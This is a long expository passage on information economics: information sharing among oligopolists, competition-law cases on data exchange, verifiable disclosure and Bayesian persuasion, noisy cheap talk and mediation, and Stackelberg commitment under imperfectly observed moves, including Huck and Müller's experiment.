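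Kirby also surveyed 64 trade associations. Of these, 24 ran an information exchange, and 8 of the 24 gave the results only to firms that took part. Most exchanges therefore lacked the rule that makes sharing stable in the model. Their members may have had other reasons to contribute, or the incentive to withhold may have been too weak to matter.

Firms can also share information with some rivals and exclude others. Currarini and Feri (2007), in *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that some sharing can be an equilibrium if pairs of firms can make exclusive agreements. This holds even for identical products and a common demand shock, provided that the errors in the firms' estimates are correlated. Two firms that swap estimates can then better predict what the other firms believe about demand and how much they will produce. The outsiders learn nothing, so their output does not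 become more closely tied to that of the pair. The pair gains more when there are more outsiders.

### What consumers gain or lose

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay. In the flour market, it is half the square of total output, so consumers also gain when output varies more. They buy most when flour is plentiful relative to demand.

| What the mills know and share | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
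|---|---|---|---|
| Only A knows demand | 52.25 | 51.13 | 103.38 |
| A reveals demand | 52 | 52 | 104 |
| Each knows only its own cost | 54.5 | 52.25 | 106.75 |
| Both reveal their costs | 60 | 51 | 111 |

When the mills share news about demand, both expand in good times, and consumers gain. When they share news about costs, one mill's expansion partly offsets the other's contraction. Total output becomes steadier and consumers lose, although society as a whole gains because the lower-cost mill makes more of the flour. Left to themselves, the mills therefore share news about costs, which hurts consumers, and withhold news about demand, which would help them. Kirby suggests this may be why government agencies, rather than trade associations, often publish industry statistics.

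The effect on consumers can differ when firms compete over time. In the model of Jeitschko and colleagues, two firms set prices in two periods, and each firm raises its first price to make its rival think that its costs are high. Doing so is pointless if a trade association will circulate the firms' cost forecasts after the first period. The firms then charge less at first and invest more in forecasting. Consumers always gain, but the firms gain only if their costs are very uncertain.

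All these comparisons assume that the mills keep competing. Clarke pointed out that firms with different views of demand find it hard to agree on how much to restrict output, and that pooling their data removes this obstacle. If the mills learned demand together and then acted as one seller, their joint profit would be 58.5 and consumer surplus would fall to 29.25. The total would be 87.75, which is 16.25 less than if they shared data and still competed. Sharing data while competing raises the total by only 0.62 compared with not sharing. So in this example, society is better off with a ban on sharing if sharing raises the chance of collusion by more than about 4 percentage points.

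Even without colluding, firms have a reason to share information if they know their own costs, if their products differ enough, or if their production costs rise steeply. Clarke therefore went too far in concluding that one can presume collusion if all the firms in an industry pool their information without paying each other.

### Evidence from markets

Data from real markets mostly concern exchanges of prices and sales, so they test the link with collusion more than the models of demand and cost. The Danish government once published the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to strengthen competition. Within a year, average prices of the reported grades had risen by 15 to 20 per cent. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note, reports that researchers later attributed the rise to weaker price competition,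 and that Denmark dropped the disclosure requirement. When prices are published, a firm can't use a secret discount to win customers before its rivals react.

Restricting information can also raise prices. In Australia, one petrol retailer lost access to a service through which it and its rivals had been sharing prices at high frequency. Margins rose afterwards, according to a 2025 study by Byrne and colleagues that the OECD describes. Being unable to follow its rivals' prices closely committed the retailer to charging more. Its ignorance changed what others did, as happens when a bargainer refuses to see the other side's demand.

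### How competition law treats the exchange of data

Competition authorities have to decide whether an exchange of data is illegal by itself or only as part of a cartel. A legal chapter in *The Pros and Cons*, a 2006 volume from Konkurrensverket, the Swedish competition authority, argued that under European law only exchanges about future prices should count as restrictions by their nature, and that the authority should have to show that any other exchange has a harmful effect. In an early case from the 1980s, the European Commission fined firms 50,000 euros for an agreement that let each of them work out its two main rivals' sales every quarter.

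The penalties are now much larger. In 2019, Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks a total of 225 million euros for exchanging data that included their loan margins. It did not allege that the banks had agreed on prices. The European Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that exchanging such confidential information can be illegal by its nature if it removes uncertainty about what competitors will do. In the United States, an exchange can also be illegal without a separate agreement to fix prices, but courts generally ask whether it tends to harm competition in the particular market.

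Norway's competition authority fined three grocery groups 4.9 billion kroner for letting each other's employees collect shelf prices several times a day. The prices were public, but the authority found that rivals could match any cut within hours, which left little reason to cut prices. An appeals tribunal upheld the decision. Proving harm can be difficult, however. In Spain, cigarette makers had received daily data on each other's sales through a wholesaler. A court rejected the case against them in 2025, partly because the authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the data. Some of the supposed effects had also continued after access to the data ended.

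South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an exchange of information did not by itself prove an agreement between noodle makers. Legislators amended the country's law on collusion in 2020 to include such exchanges, and Mexico's legislators did the same in 2025.

Authorities have traditionally worried less about old data and industry averages. The OECD note cites a model by Awaya and Krishna in which even total sales figures can sustain almost perfect collusion, if firms can infer from them what their rivals did. Averages can also affect output without collusion. In a market with several mills like the ones above, each mill's best output depends on its rivals' costs only through their total. A mill that knows its own cost can work out this total from the industry average, so publishing the average has the same effect as publishing every mill's cost.

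Authorities may require noise, as in the case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Department of Justice alleged that the software used these landlords' confidential data to push rents up. A settlement proposed in 2025 would bar the software from using such data when recommending rents, but would let the company train its models on confidential data that were at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases. The delay makes the data less informative about current rents but not useless, so a legal rule, rather than the firms' own choice, sets the intermediate level of noise.

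## Committing to a test of oneself, and adding noise to messages

Firms that agree in advance to share their figures have to share the bad ones too, but a student who has already seen her exam mark can keep it to herself if it is bad.

### Why silence gives bad news away

Suppose marks are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a university gives each applicant a scholarship in proportion to the mark it expects her to have. She can send her certificate or keep it, but she cannot forge one. If nobody sent a certificate, the university would expect a mark of 50 from everyone, so every student with more than 50 would gain by sending hers. The university would then expect only 25 from a student who sent nothing, so everyone above 25 would send hers too. The argument repeats until only a student with a mark of 0 has no reason to disclose it. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford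 Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a classic analysis of it in 1981.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop if the sender may have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the students never receive a certificate and cannot prove this. A student who has one hides it if her mark is below what the university expects from a silent applicant. This cutoff is about 41. Out of 100 students, 50 have no certificate and an average mark of 50, and about 21 hide marks that average 21, so the silent applicants average about 41. The cutoff falls to 24 if only 10 per cent of students lack a certificate, and to 9 if 1 per cent do. Students can therefore hide bad marks as long as there is some chance, however small, that a certificate is missing.

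Unravelling also requires the university to reward every small improvement, as Titova and Zhang explain in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025). Suppose it only admits or rejects students, and admits anyone whose expected mark is at least 70. Every student with 40 or more could send an official statement that her mark is at least 40. These students average 70, so the university admits them all. A student with 90 gains nothing by proving her exact mark, and a student with 30 cannot get the statement. In this equilibrium, 60 per cent of students get in, compared with 30 per cent if everyone reveals her exact mark.

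### A test chosen before the facts are known

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked what test someone should choose if he must choose before knowing the facts and cannot hide the result. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report everything he finds.

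The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that implicates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones.

| Share of innocent defendants implicated | Share of all defendants implicated | Probability of guilt if implicated | Share of all defendants convicted |
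|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 3/7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best test implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions, but she cannot do better than follow it. Her verdict is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as if she acquitted everyone without a test, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

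The prosecutor can win some convictions without noise but needs it to raise the conviction rate. For example, the judge convicts at least half of all defendants only if a test of this kind implicates between two sevenths and three sevenths of the innocent ones.

### Finding the best test on a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method works for any payoffs. The prosecutor's payoff, graphed against the judge's belief in guilt, is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. A test replaces the initial belief of 0.3 with several possible posteriors that average 0.3, and for any set of posteriors with this average, some test produces them.

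If a test has two possible results, a straight line joins the points on the graph at the two posteriors, and the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height of this line above 0.3. The highest line runs from a payoff of 0 at a belief of 0 to a payoff of 1 at a belief of 0.5, and its height above 0.3 is 0.6. The best test therefore produces posteriors of 0 and 0.5. For these to average 0.3, the judge must reach 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the test then implicates an innocent defendant with probability 0.6 × 0.5/0.7, or 3/7.

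Doing this for every initial belief gives the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the payoff graph, as in Aumann and Maschler's theorem on repeated games. Economists call this construction *concavification*. The sender does best to reveal nothing if the payoff graph is concave, and everything if it is convex. The prosecutor's graph is neither, because it jumps at 0.5, and the best test is partly informative.

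Two features of this test apply more generally. The judge acquits only when she is certain of innocence, because the prosecutor could have used any remaining chance of guilt to support more convictions. When she convicts, she is only just willing to, because making her more certain would not help the prosecutor. The analysis assumes that she convicts when she is indifferent. If she would acquit instead, the prosecutor can implicate slightly fewer innocent people and still win almost 60 per cent of cases.

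### When several parties choose tests

Suppose a defence lawyer can order tests too, the judge sees all the results, and each side can build on the other's tests. After the prosecutor's best test, the judge thinks an implicated defendant is guilty with probability 0.5. The defence could add a test that proves guilt for 2 per cent of guilty defendants and shows nothing otherwise. It would show nothing for 99 per cent of implicated defendants, and the judge would acquit them because her probability of guilt would fall to 0.495.

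The prosecutor would then want a further test. He gains from more testing whenever the judge's belief is above 0 but below 0.5, and the defence gains whenever it is at least 0.5 but below 1. One side therefore has a reason to add a test until the judge is certain, so if neither side randomises over tests, the judge learns the truth and convicts in 30 per cent of cases.

Having more parties does not guarantee full disclosure. If two prosecutors both want convictions, the test that convicts 60 per cent is still an equilibrium. So is full disclosure, because neither prosecutor can take back what the other has revealed.

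Competition also has less effect if each party can only order tests of itself. Suppose two people apply for a job, each is suitable with probability 0.3 independently of the other, and the employer hires whoever seems more likely to be suitable. If one took a perfect test, the other could reveal nothing, leave the employer's belief at 0.3, and get the job whenever the test showed the first to be unsuitable, which is 70 per cent of the time. Full disclosure by both is therefore not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, each chooses a test that makes the employer's belief about him equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. An applicant's chance of getting the job then rises in proportion to the employer's belief about him up to 0.6, so no other test gives him a better chance.

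More applicants bring the outcome closer to full disclosure, because someone with many rivals gains little from seeming fairly good. Each applicant has a 30 per cent chance of being suitable. In the corresponding equilibrium with ten applicants, each has a 29 per cent chance of being suitable and proving it. When an applicant doesn't prove it, the employer thinks he has less than a 14 per cent chance of being suitable.

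### What commitment is worth

A prosecutor who cannot commit to a test may fail to persuade the judge. If he can make any claim and she cannot check it, he will always claim that the defendant is guilty, so she ignores him. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) compares this case, which economists call *cheap talk*, with two kinds of commitment. The table also includes a prosecutor who learns the truth and then decides whether to prove it.

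| What the prosecutor can do | Share convicted |
|---|---|
| Make claims that the judge cannot check | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then prove it or withhold the proof | 0.30 |
| Commit to a test, but only one without random errors | 0.30 |
| Commit to any test | 0.60 |

Kamenica and Lin prove that with finitely many states and actions, and for almost all payoffs, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when his best rule under commitment involves randomness. Suppose a rule without randomness is best. In each state, the sender must then like the resulting action at least as much as any other action his messages could produce. Otherwise he could do better by sending the message that leads to an action he prefers in that state a small fraction of the time. The receiver is almost never exactly indifferent, so she would still respond to each message as before. The sender therefore has no reason to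 lie, and the receiver can believe him even without commitment.

If a school's grades influence employers and committing to a public grading policy would help the school, then it must also prefer to give different grades to some students who are alike in every way that matters to it or to employers. If the school does best by treating like students alike, teachers' discretionary grades work just as well as a policy. When there are many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all possible payoffs if the receiver has two actions, and for about 1 in 27 if she has three. Commitment can still help when randomness is banned. For a prosecutor who must avoid random errors, it raises the conviction rate from 0 to 30 per cent.

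Committing to a test may be easier than it seems. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that major medical journals only publish clinical trials that were publicly registered before they started. The two also show that the sender must publicly limit what he will learn but doesn't have to commit to reporting it. It is enough that the receiver sees which test the sender chose and that the sender can prove the result. If the prosecutor then withholds the result, the judge assumes that the test cleared the defendant, just as the university assumes the worst about a missing mark. Kamenica (2019) makes the same point in a survey of the field.

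The choice of test must be visible, though. According to *On the Price of Transparency*, a sender never earns more by hiding his disclosure rule from the receiver. Hiding the rule can leave him with an arbitrarily small fraction of what he would earn if the receiver knew it, but when their interests are strictly opposed, as in a zero-sum game, he earns the same either way.

### Disclosure that does as well as commitment

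The students who proved only that their marks were at least 40 did as well as they could have by committing to a test, because no test can persuade the university to admit more than 60 per cent. Titova and Zhang show that a sender can reach his commitment payoff with verifiable statements if and only if, in some outcome that is best for him under commitment, the receiver's action is not random in any state and the sender gets at least as much in each state as he would by proving that state. Such an outcome exists when the receiver has two actions and the states form a continuous range.

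The prosecutor's best test fails the first condition because it treats innocent defendants differently at random. But suppose he can also prove the defendant's date of birth, which is unrelated to guilt. He could then prove that "the defendant is guilty or was born in the first 156 days of the year". This is true of all guilty defendants and about three sevenths of innocent ones, so the judge is willing to convict when the prosecutor proves it. He cannot prove it of an innocent person born later in the year. So there is an equilibrium in which the judge convicts almost 60 per cent of defendants without the prosecutor committing to a test. In another equilibrium, the judge convicts only if the prosecutor proves guilt outright.

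In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study cases in which proving everything never helps the sender. Suppose the buyer from the first pricing example, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, knows that value exactly. If she says nothing, the seller charges 0.5 and she averages 0.125, as before. If she proves her value, he charges that amount. She does better on average by proving only that her value is between 1/2 and 1, or between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down. The seller's best price is then the bottom of the range, so she always buys and averages 0.167. If she makes any other statement, he assumes the highest value that fits it and charges that.

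Ali and colleagues prove that disclosure equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any pair of payoffs that a committed information structure could produce. They assume that the sender never strictly gains by revealing everything, that for every statement there is a worst-case type the receiver can suspect, and that beliefs and payoffs vary continuously. In this example, the buyer can get anything from 0 to almost 0.25. So she does not need commitment if the players settle on her favourite equilibrium, but being able to disclose can also leave her worse off than having no way to prove anything. Ali and colleagues draw the same conclusion about letting customers show insurers their genetic test results.

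### Agents who choose how noisy their results are

The judge can see how accurate the prosecutor's test is, but an investor looking at a fund manager's returns may not know how much risk produced them. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) studies agents who know whether they are good or bad and secretly choose how much noise to add to their results. The agents cannot change their average result or alter a result after it occurs.

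Suppose good managers average 1 and bad ones average 0, the two are equally common, and results are normally distributed. No manager can reduce his standard deviation below 0.25. The investor keeps a manager if he is more likely to be good than bad. If everyone had a standard deviation of 0.25, she would keep those with results above 0.5, which would include 98 per cent of the good managers and 2 per cent of the bad. But a bad manager would then take more risk to improve his chance of exceeding 0.5, and once bad managers do this, most of the very high results are theirs.

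In equilibrium, good managers keep their standard deviation at 0.25 and bad ones raise theirs to about 1.02. The investor keeps managers whose results are between 0.56 and 1.57, so she dismisses a manager who returns 2. She now keeps 95 per cent of the good managers and 23 per cent of the bad, so the extra noise helps only the bad ones. They don't add more because that would push their results above 1.57 too often. Espinosa and Ray prove that if the unavoidable noise is small enough, every equilibrium has this form, apart from trivial ones in which the investor ignores results.

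In *Noisy Agents*, an earlier version, Espinosa and Ray (2018) make it costly to move the noise above or below a natural level. The investor can use a simple cutoff in equilibrium, keeping everyone above it, only if good and bad agents choose the same noise. For given averages and prior beliefs, at most one noise level allows such an equilibrium, and that level does not depend on the cost of changing the noise. Agents would choose it only if the cost happened to have the right slope there, so a simple cutoff is almost never an equilibrium. In some cases there is an equilibrium in which good agents take more risk and the investor dismisses agents with middling results, but Espinosa and Ray consider it less likely.

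### A messenger who may not arrive

Noise can make a message believable when nobody can verify it. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, credit the idea to Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook, which has an example with two states, three actions and a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. The example below has the same features. The owner of a distant trading post must choose whether to expand it, keep it as it is or close it. Trade is equally likely to be good or bad, and his agent there knows which. The table gives the agent's payoff first.

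| State of trade | Expand | Keep | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Bad | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If messages always arrive, the agent cannot tell the owner anything useful. If he believed her, he would expand the post after good news and close it after bad. But when trade is bad, she prefers expansion to closure, so she would report good news then as well. He therefore ignores her and keeps the post as it is, which gives him 2.

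Now suppose that half of all pigeons get lost. The agent sends one if trade is good and none if it is bad. When a pigeon arrives, the owner expands. When none arrives, he thinks trade is good with probability one third, because the pigeon may have got lost, and he is just willing to keep the post. If trade is bad, the agent now gets 2 by staying silent and would get only 1.5 on average by sending a pigeon. If trade is good, she expects 1 instead of 0. The owner expects 2.25, so both benefit on average.

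Let λ be the probability that a pigeon gets lost. An equilibrium in which the agent always reports good trade and never falsely reports it requires λ to be at least one half. If λ were lower, silence would be such strong evidence of bad trade that the owner would close the post, and the agent would no longer be willing to stay silent when trade is bad. Between one third and one half, communication is still possible if she sometimes sends a pigeon when trade is bad and the owner sometimes closes the post after silence. Below one third, no equilibrium conveys any information.

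### Noise when the answer is a number

Blume and colleagues start from a model of cheap talk that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982. Suppose a department needs a budget of θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the department head knows θ. The finance director wants to grant exactly θ, but the department head wants θ + b. Each loses the square of the difference between the grant and the amount they want.

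If b is 0.1 and messages always arrive, she can credibly say only whether θ is above or below 0.3. The director grants 0.65 if she says above and 0.15 if she says below. At θ = 0.3 she wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so she is indifferent between them. The director's average loss is 0.0308, compared with 0.0833 if they don't communicate.

Suppose instead that 1 message in 126 gets lost. There is now an equilibrium with three ranges:

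- If θ is below 0.04, the head stays silent and gets 0.10.
- If θ is between 0.04 and 0.32, she sends one message and gets 0.18.
- If θ is above 0.32, she sends another and gets 0.66.

When the director hears nothing, there is a one in six chance that a message got lost. He therefore grants 0.10 instead of the 0.02 he would grant if he knew θ was below 0.04. This is generous enough for departments with small needs to stay silent. The finer division would reduce the director's loss by 0.0028 if no messages were lost. Lost messages directly add about 0.0004 to it, and being unable to tell a lost message from silence adds another 0.0015. His average loss falls to 0.0300. In Blume and colleagues' main model, an error replaces the message with a random one instead of losing it, but they show that the result is the same.

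When b is below one quarter, some communication is possible without noise, and a small amount of noise improves it except at isolated values such as 1/8 and 1/18. When b is between one quarter and one half, communication requires noise, but any amount makes it possible. If b is 0.3, for example, losing about 13 per cent of messages is best. When b is one half or more, noise does not help.

Unlike the trading post example, this model has no minimum noise level, because the range of departments that stay silent can shrink along with the noise, which keeps silence ambiguous even if few messages get lost. At the trading post, trade is bad half the time, so a few lost pigeons hardly change what silence means. Blume and colleagues also construct equilibria with infinitely many ranges, which never exist without noise. When b is 0.1, a noise level of about 10 per cent is enough for these equilibria,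 but Blume and colleagues do not show that less noise would fail. More ranges also do not always convey more information.

### What a mediator can add

The head could also report to a mediator, who then recommends a grant that the director is free to ignore. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that no mediator can reduce the director's average loss below b(1 − b)/3 when b is at most one half. With b at 0.1, this limit is 0.03. The channel that loses 1 message in 126 reaches the same limit, so noise at the right level is as good as the best mediator.

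The mediator must also randomise to reach the limit, except at the isolated values of b where noise does not help. If he only passed on or withheld what the head told him, he would add nothing, because she could withhold it herself. Goltsman and colleagues show that a scheme is optimal exactly when a head who needs nothing gets the budget she most wants, which is b. The silent departments in the example get 0.10, as this condition requires.

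Two people can sometimes create the randomness themselves. If b is at most 1/8, they can reach the same limit with two rounds of direct talk. The head first says whether θ is above some level, while both send random messages that jointly determine whether she will say more, so neither can control the outcome alone. If b is between 1/8 and one half, no fixed number of rounds does as well as the best mediator.

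| Arrangement, with b = 0.1 | Director's average loss |
|---|---|
| No communication | 0.0833 |
| One message that always arrives | 0.0308 |
| The best noisy channel, or the best mediator | 0.0300 |
| The best arbitrator, whose decision is binding | 0.0087 |
| The head commits in advance to tell the truth | 0 |

Commitment helps far more than noise here. The best arbitrator adds no noise and lets the head choose any budget up to 1 − b. If the head could commit to a rule before learning θ, she would commit to telling the truth, because her average loss is always b² more than the director's and so she too does best when he is fully informed. The prosecutor, by contrast, used his commitment to add noise because he wanted a conviction whatever the facts were.

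### Advisers who pay for what they know

The department head knows θ for free, but in Pei's (2015) *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, an adviser must pay to learn it, and the person she advises cannot see how much she learned. She chooses how finely to divide the possible values of θ, and a coarser division costs less. Pei proves that she passes on everything she learns, even if the two want different things.

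Investors merged signals that called for the same action for the same reason. If she is willing to send the same message in two cases, she can save money by not distinguishing them. The other person acts as before because he cannot see that she bought less information.

The result applies if she starts with no private information, has no other use for what she learns and does not randomise over what to buy. It fails if the other person can see what she buys, because buying less would then change how he responds to her messages. She might therefore buy information and keep some of it to herself.

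The adviser acquires only information she is willing to reveal, so the listener may still be poorly informed even though she reports honestly. In the budget model, the cost of information also affects which departments' needs the director learns most precisely. Pei assumes that dividing the range into intervals costs c times one minus the sum of their cubed lengths. With b at 0.1, there are equilibria in which the head distinguishes small needs more finely than large ones if c is below 0.05, as she would if information were free. If c is between about 0.117 and 0.167, there are equilibria in which she distinguishes large needs more finely. At the boundary between two intervals, she would prefer the larger grant, so she is tempted to move the boundary down. When the lower interval is longer, moving it down would make the intervals more equal, which costs more. If c is high enough, this extra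 cost outweighs the benefit of the larger grant.

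## Moving first when the move is seen imperfectly

Noise can obscure a player's actions as well as his messages. This matters to anyone who hopes to gain by moving first, because he gains only if the others respond to his move.

In the earlier example, the price in a good year is 20 minus total output. The leader produces 10 and earns 50, because the follower sees this and produces only 5. If they chose at the same time, each would produce 6.67 and earn 44.4. Heinrich von Stackelberg described this advantage in 1934. The leader's best reply to 5, however, is 7.5, which would earn him 56.25 if the follower stayed at 5. He keeps to 10 only because she would see the cut and produce more.

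### Why a small error can remove the advantage

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used a smaller version of this game in which each firm chooses between two outputs. The table gives payoffs in German marks, listing the leader's first.

| | Follower produces low | Follower produces normal |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces high | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader produces normal | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

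Whatever the follower does, the leader earns 1.60 more from normal output than from high output. The follower does best by producing low output if the leader's is high and normal output if his is normal. In either case, she earns 1.60 less if she makes the other choice. If they move at the same time, both produce normal output and the leader earns 3.20. If she sees his output before choosing hers, he produces high output, she produces low output, and he earns 4.80.

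Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's output, and the report is wrong with probability ε. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even the slightest error removes the leader's advantage if nobody randomises. If the leader always produced high in equilibrium, the follower would know this, so she would attribute any report of normal output to error and still produce low. But then the leader could switch to normal and earn 6.40, because the follower's output would not change. The only pure equilibrium is therefore for both to produce normal and for the follower to ignore the report.

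The same argument shows that such a game has the same pure equilibria as the game with simultaneous moves, if two conditions hold. First, every report must be possible after every action. Otherwise the follower could learn from some reports that the leader had not done what she expected. Second, the follower must have only one best reply to each action. If she had two, she could choose between them based on the report without lowering her own payoff, and so reward or punish the leader.

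### A leader who is slightly unpredictable

The argument fails if the leader randomises, because the follower can then learn something from the report. Let p be the probability that he chooses high output. A false report of normal output occurs with probability pε, and a true one with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). Her two mistakes are equally bad for her, so after a report of normal output she is willing to reply either way when these probabilities are equal, which requires p = 1 − ε.

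For example, suppose reports are wrong 10 per cent of the time and the leader chooses high output in 90 games out of 100. Nine of those 90 games produce a false report of normal output. He chooses normal output in the other ten, and nine of those produce a true report of it. A report of normal output is therefore as likely to be true as false. If he chose high output more often, most reports of normal output would be false and the follower would ignore them. He would then have no reason to choose high output.

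The leader must also be willing to randomise. Suppose the follower always produces low after a report of high output, and does so with probability y after a report of normal output. She then replies with low with probability 1 − ε + εy if he produces high, and with probability ε + (1 − ε)y if he produces normal. A low reply is worth 3.20 to him in either case, and producing high costs him 1.60. He is therefore indifferent if producing high raises the chance of a low reply by one half:

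(1 − 2ε)(1 − y) = 1/2, so y = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

| Error ε | Leader produces high | Follower produces low after a report of normal | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.78 | 2.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 4.60 | 2.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 4.27 | 2.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.60 |

As the error shrinks, the outcome approaches the one with perfect observation, and the leader's payoff approaches 4.80. If the error is above 25 per cent, the leader would produce the normal amount even if the follower believed every report, so this equilibrium no longer exists.

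Here the minimum noise requirement applies to the leader's behaviour. The follower's reply can depend on the report only if he takes each action with a probability of at least ε, the report's error rate. If he is more predictable than that, the report is too unreliable to change her reply. She gains nothing on average from using the report, since she would earn the same by always producing low. But if she always produced low, he would stop producing high.

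### Which equilibrium to expect

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria, and that economists had given no good reason to ignore them. They proved that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to Stackelberg's outcome when the noise is small. The game has another mixed equilibrium, in which the leader produces high only with probability ε, so they also needed a reason to expect the first one. They combined two theories of how rational players would settle on one of several equilibria, one by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten and a later one by Harsanyi. The combined theory selects the equilibrium in which the leader usually produces high.

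The case for the pure equilibrium is that it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by changing strategy alone. In the mixed equilibrium, each player could change how often he takes each action without losing anything. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked where large groups of players would end up if they gradually moved towards strategies that earn more. Under many such processes, a group that starts near the pure equilibrium converges to it, and the range of starting points from which this happens does not vanish as the error shrinks.

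Play near the mixed equilibrium can circle around it without settling, as in Matching Pennies. When most followers ignore the reports, more leaders produce the normal amount. This makes the reports useful, and once followers start using them, leaders return to high output. In finite groups where players occasionally try a strategy at random, the pure equilibrium is the only long-run outcome if there are more than 1/ε players. Only one of the processes that Oechssler and Schlag studied always leads to Stackelberg's outcome. In that process, players keep switching to the best reply to what everyone is currently doing, which requires knowledge that Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic.

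The leader need not randomise deliberately if the follower is unsure about him for some other reason. Suppose a fraction t of leaders lack the capacity to produce high, and the follower cannot tell which ones. If t is greater than ε, a report of normal output is more likely to be true than false even when all the other leaders produce high, so she acts on it. The others then strictly prefer to produce high as long as the error is below 25 per cent. If t is smaller than ε, they must randomise to make up the difference. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi 1999) examines how that value depends on both the observation noise and the uncertainty about the leader's type. Mistakes can take the place of private information. Oechssler and Schlag cite Adolph's 1996 result that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes in carrying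 out their choices.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to any number of leaders and followers. They studied the equilibria under perfect observation in which every player would also act optimally after any unexpected move. For almost all payoffs, at least one of these equilibria has an outcome close to an equilibrium outcome of the same game with slightly noisy observation. The result does not guarantee this for more than one outcome, and it can fail when payoffs contain exact ties.

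### What people do when reports are sometimes wrong

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions in Berlin in 1998. They assigned 20 pairs of economics students to each of three treatments, with error rates of 0, 1 and 10 per cent. Each student kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same partner twice. The instructions did not mention firms and labelled the actions only with letters.

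In the treatments with errors, each leader wrote his choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope. He then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the other one on the outside. The follower read the outside and made her choice before opening the envelope. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders chose the leadership action (high output in the description above).

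| Round | No error | 1 per cent error | 10 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

With a 10 per cent error, most leaders began with the action that Bagwell's result predicts but later switched to the leadership action. Huck and Müller ran another session with this error, in which 11 new pairs played ten rounds. Only 3 of the 11 leaders chose the leadership action in the first round, but 9 did in each of the last three. Followers also responded to the reports. After a report of the leadership action, less than 8 per cent of their replies were the one that the pure equilibrium prescribes.

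These results are strong evidence against the pure equilibrium as a prediction for experienced players, at least in a game this simple. They also conflict with the evolutionary prediction, since each session with a 10 per cent error had more than ten players in each role. But that prediction is about the very long run, and ten rounds may be too few to test it.

The evidence that students played the mixed equilibrium is much weaker. Leaders' choices in the final rounds were statistically compatible with it, but few followers in those rounds received a report of normal output, so the followers' replies were hard to test. The counts from all rounds fit less well. With a 10 per cent error, the equilibrium has followers producing low output after 37.5 per cent of reports of normal output, but most followers believed these reports, and they produced low output in only 10 of 84 cases.

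Followers do best to believe the reports whenever the share of leaders who produce high lies between ε and 1 − ε, which was true in 19 of the 20 rounds with errors. The leaders were less predictable than they are in the mixed equilibrium, though not always for strategic reasons. Two leaders in the longer session nearly always chose normal output because it seemed less risky. When followers believe the reports, a leader does best to produce high every time, and so benefits from commitment without deliberately mixing.

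The treatment without errors is also a poor baseline. Fewer leaders chose the leadership action in its last round than in the treatment with a 1 per cent error, and Huck and Müller suspect that the students were bored. Only three of the 23 choices of normal output in the treatment without errors could be explained by an earlier bad experience with high output. The equal counts of 14 in the fifth round therefore do not show that a 10 per cent error leaves leaders no worse off. Huck and Müller also expect that play might settle between the two predictions if there were more than two actions.

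### Errors of limited size

In the experiment, either report could follow either action. A firm that estimates a rival's output from its deliveries may be off by a few per cent, but it will not mistake a large output for a small one. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) studies this case. It builds on Maggi's model, in which firms can choose any output and the range of possible signals moves with the leader's choice.

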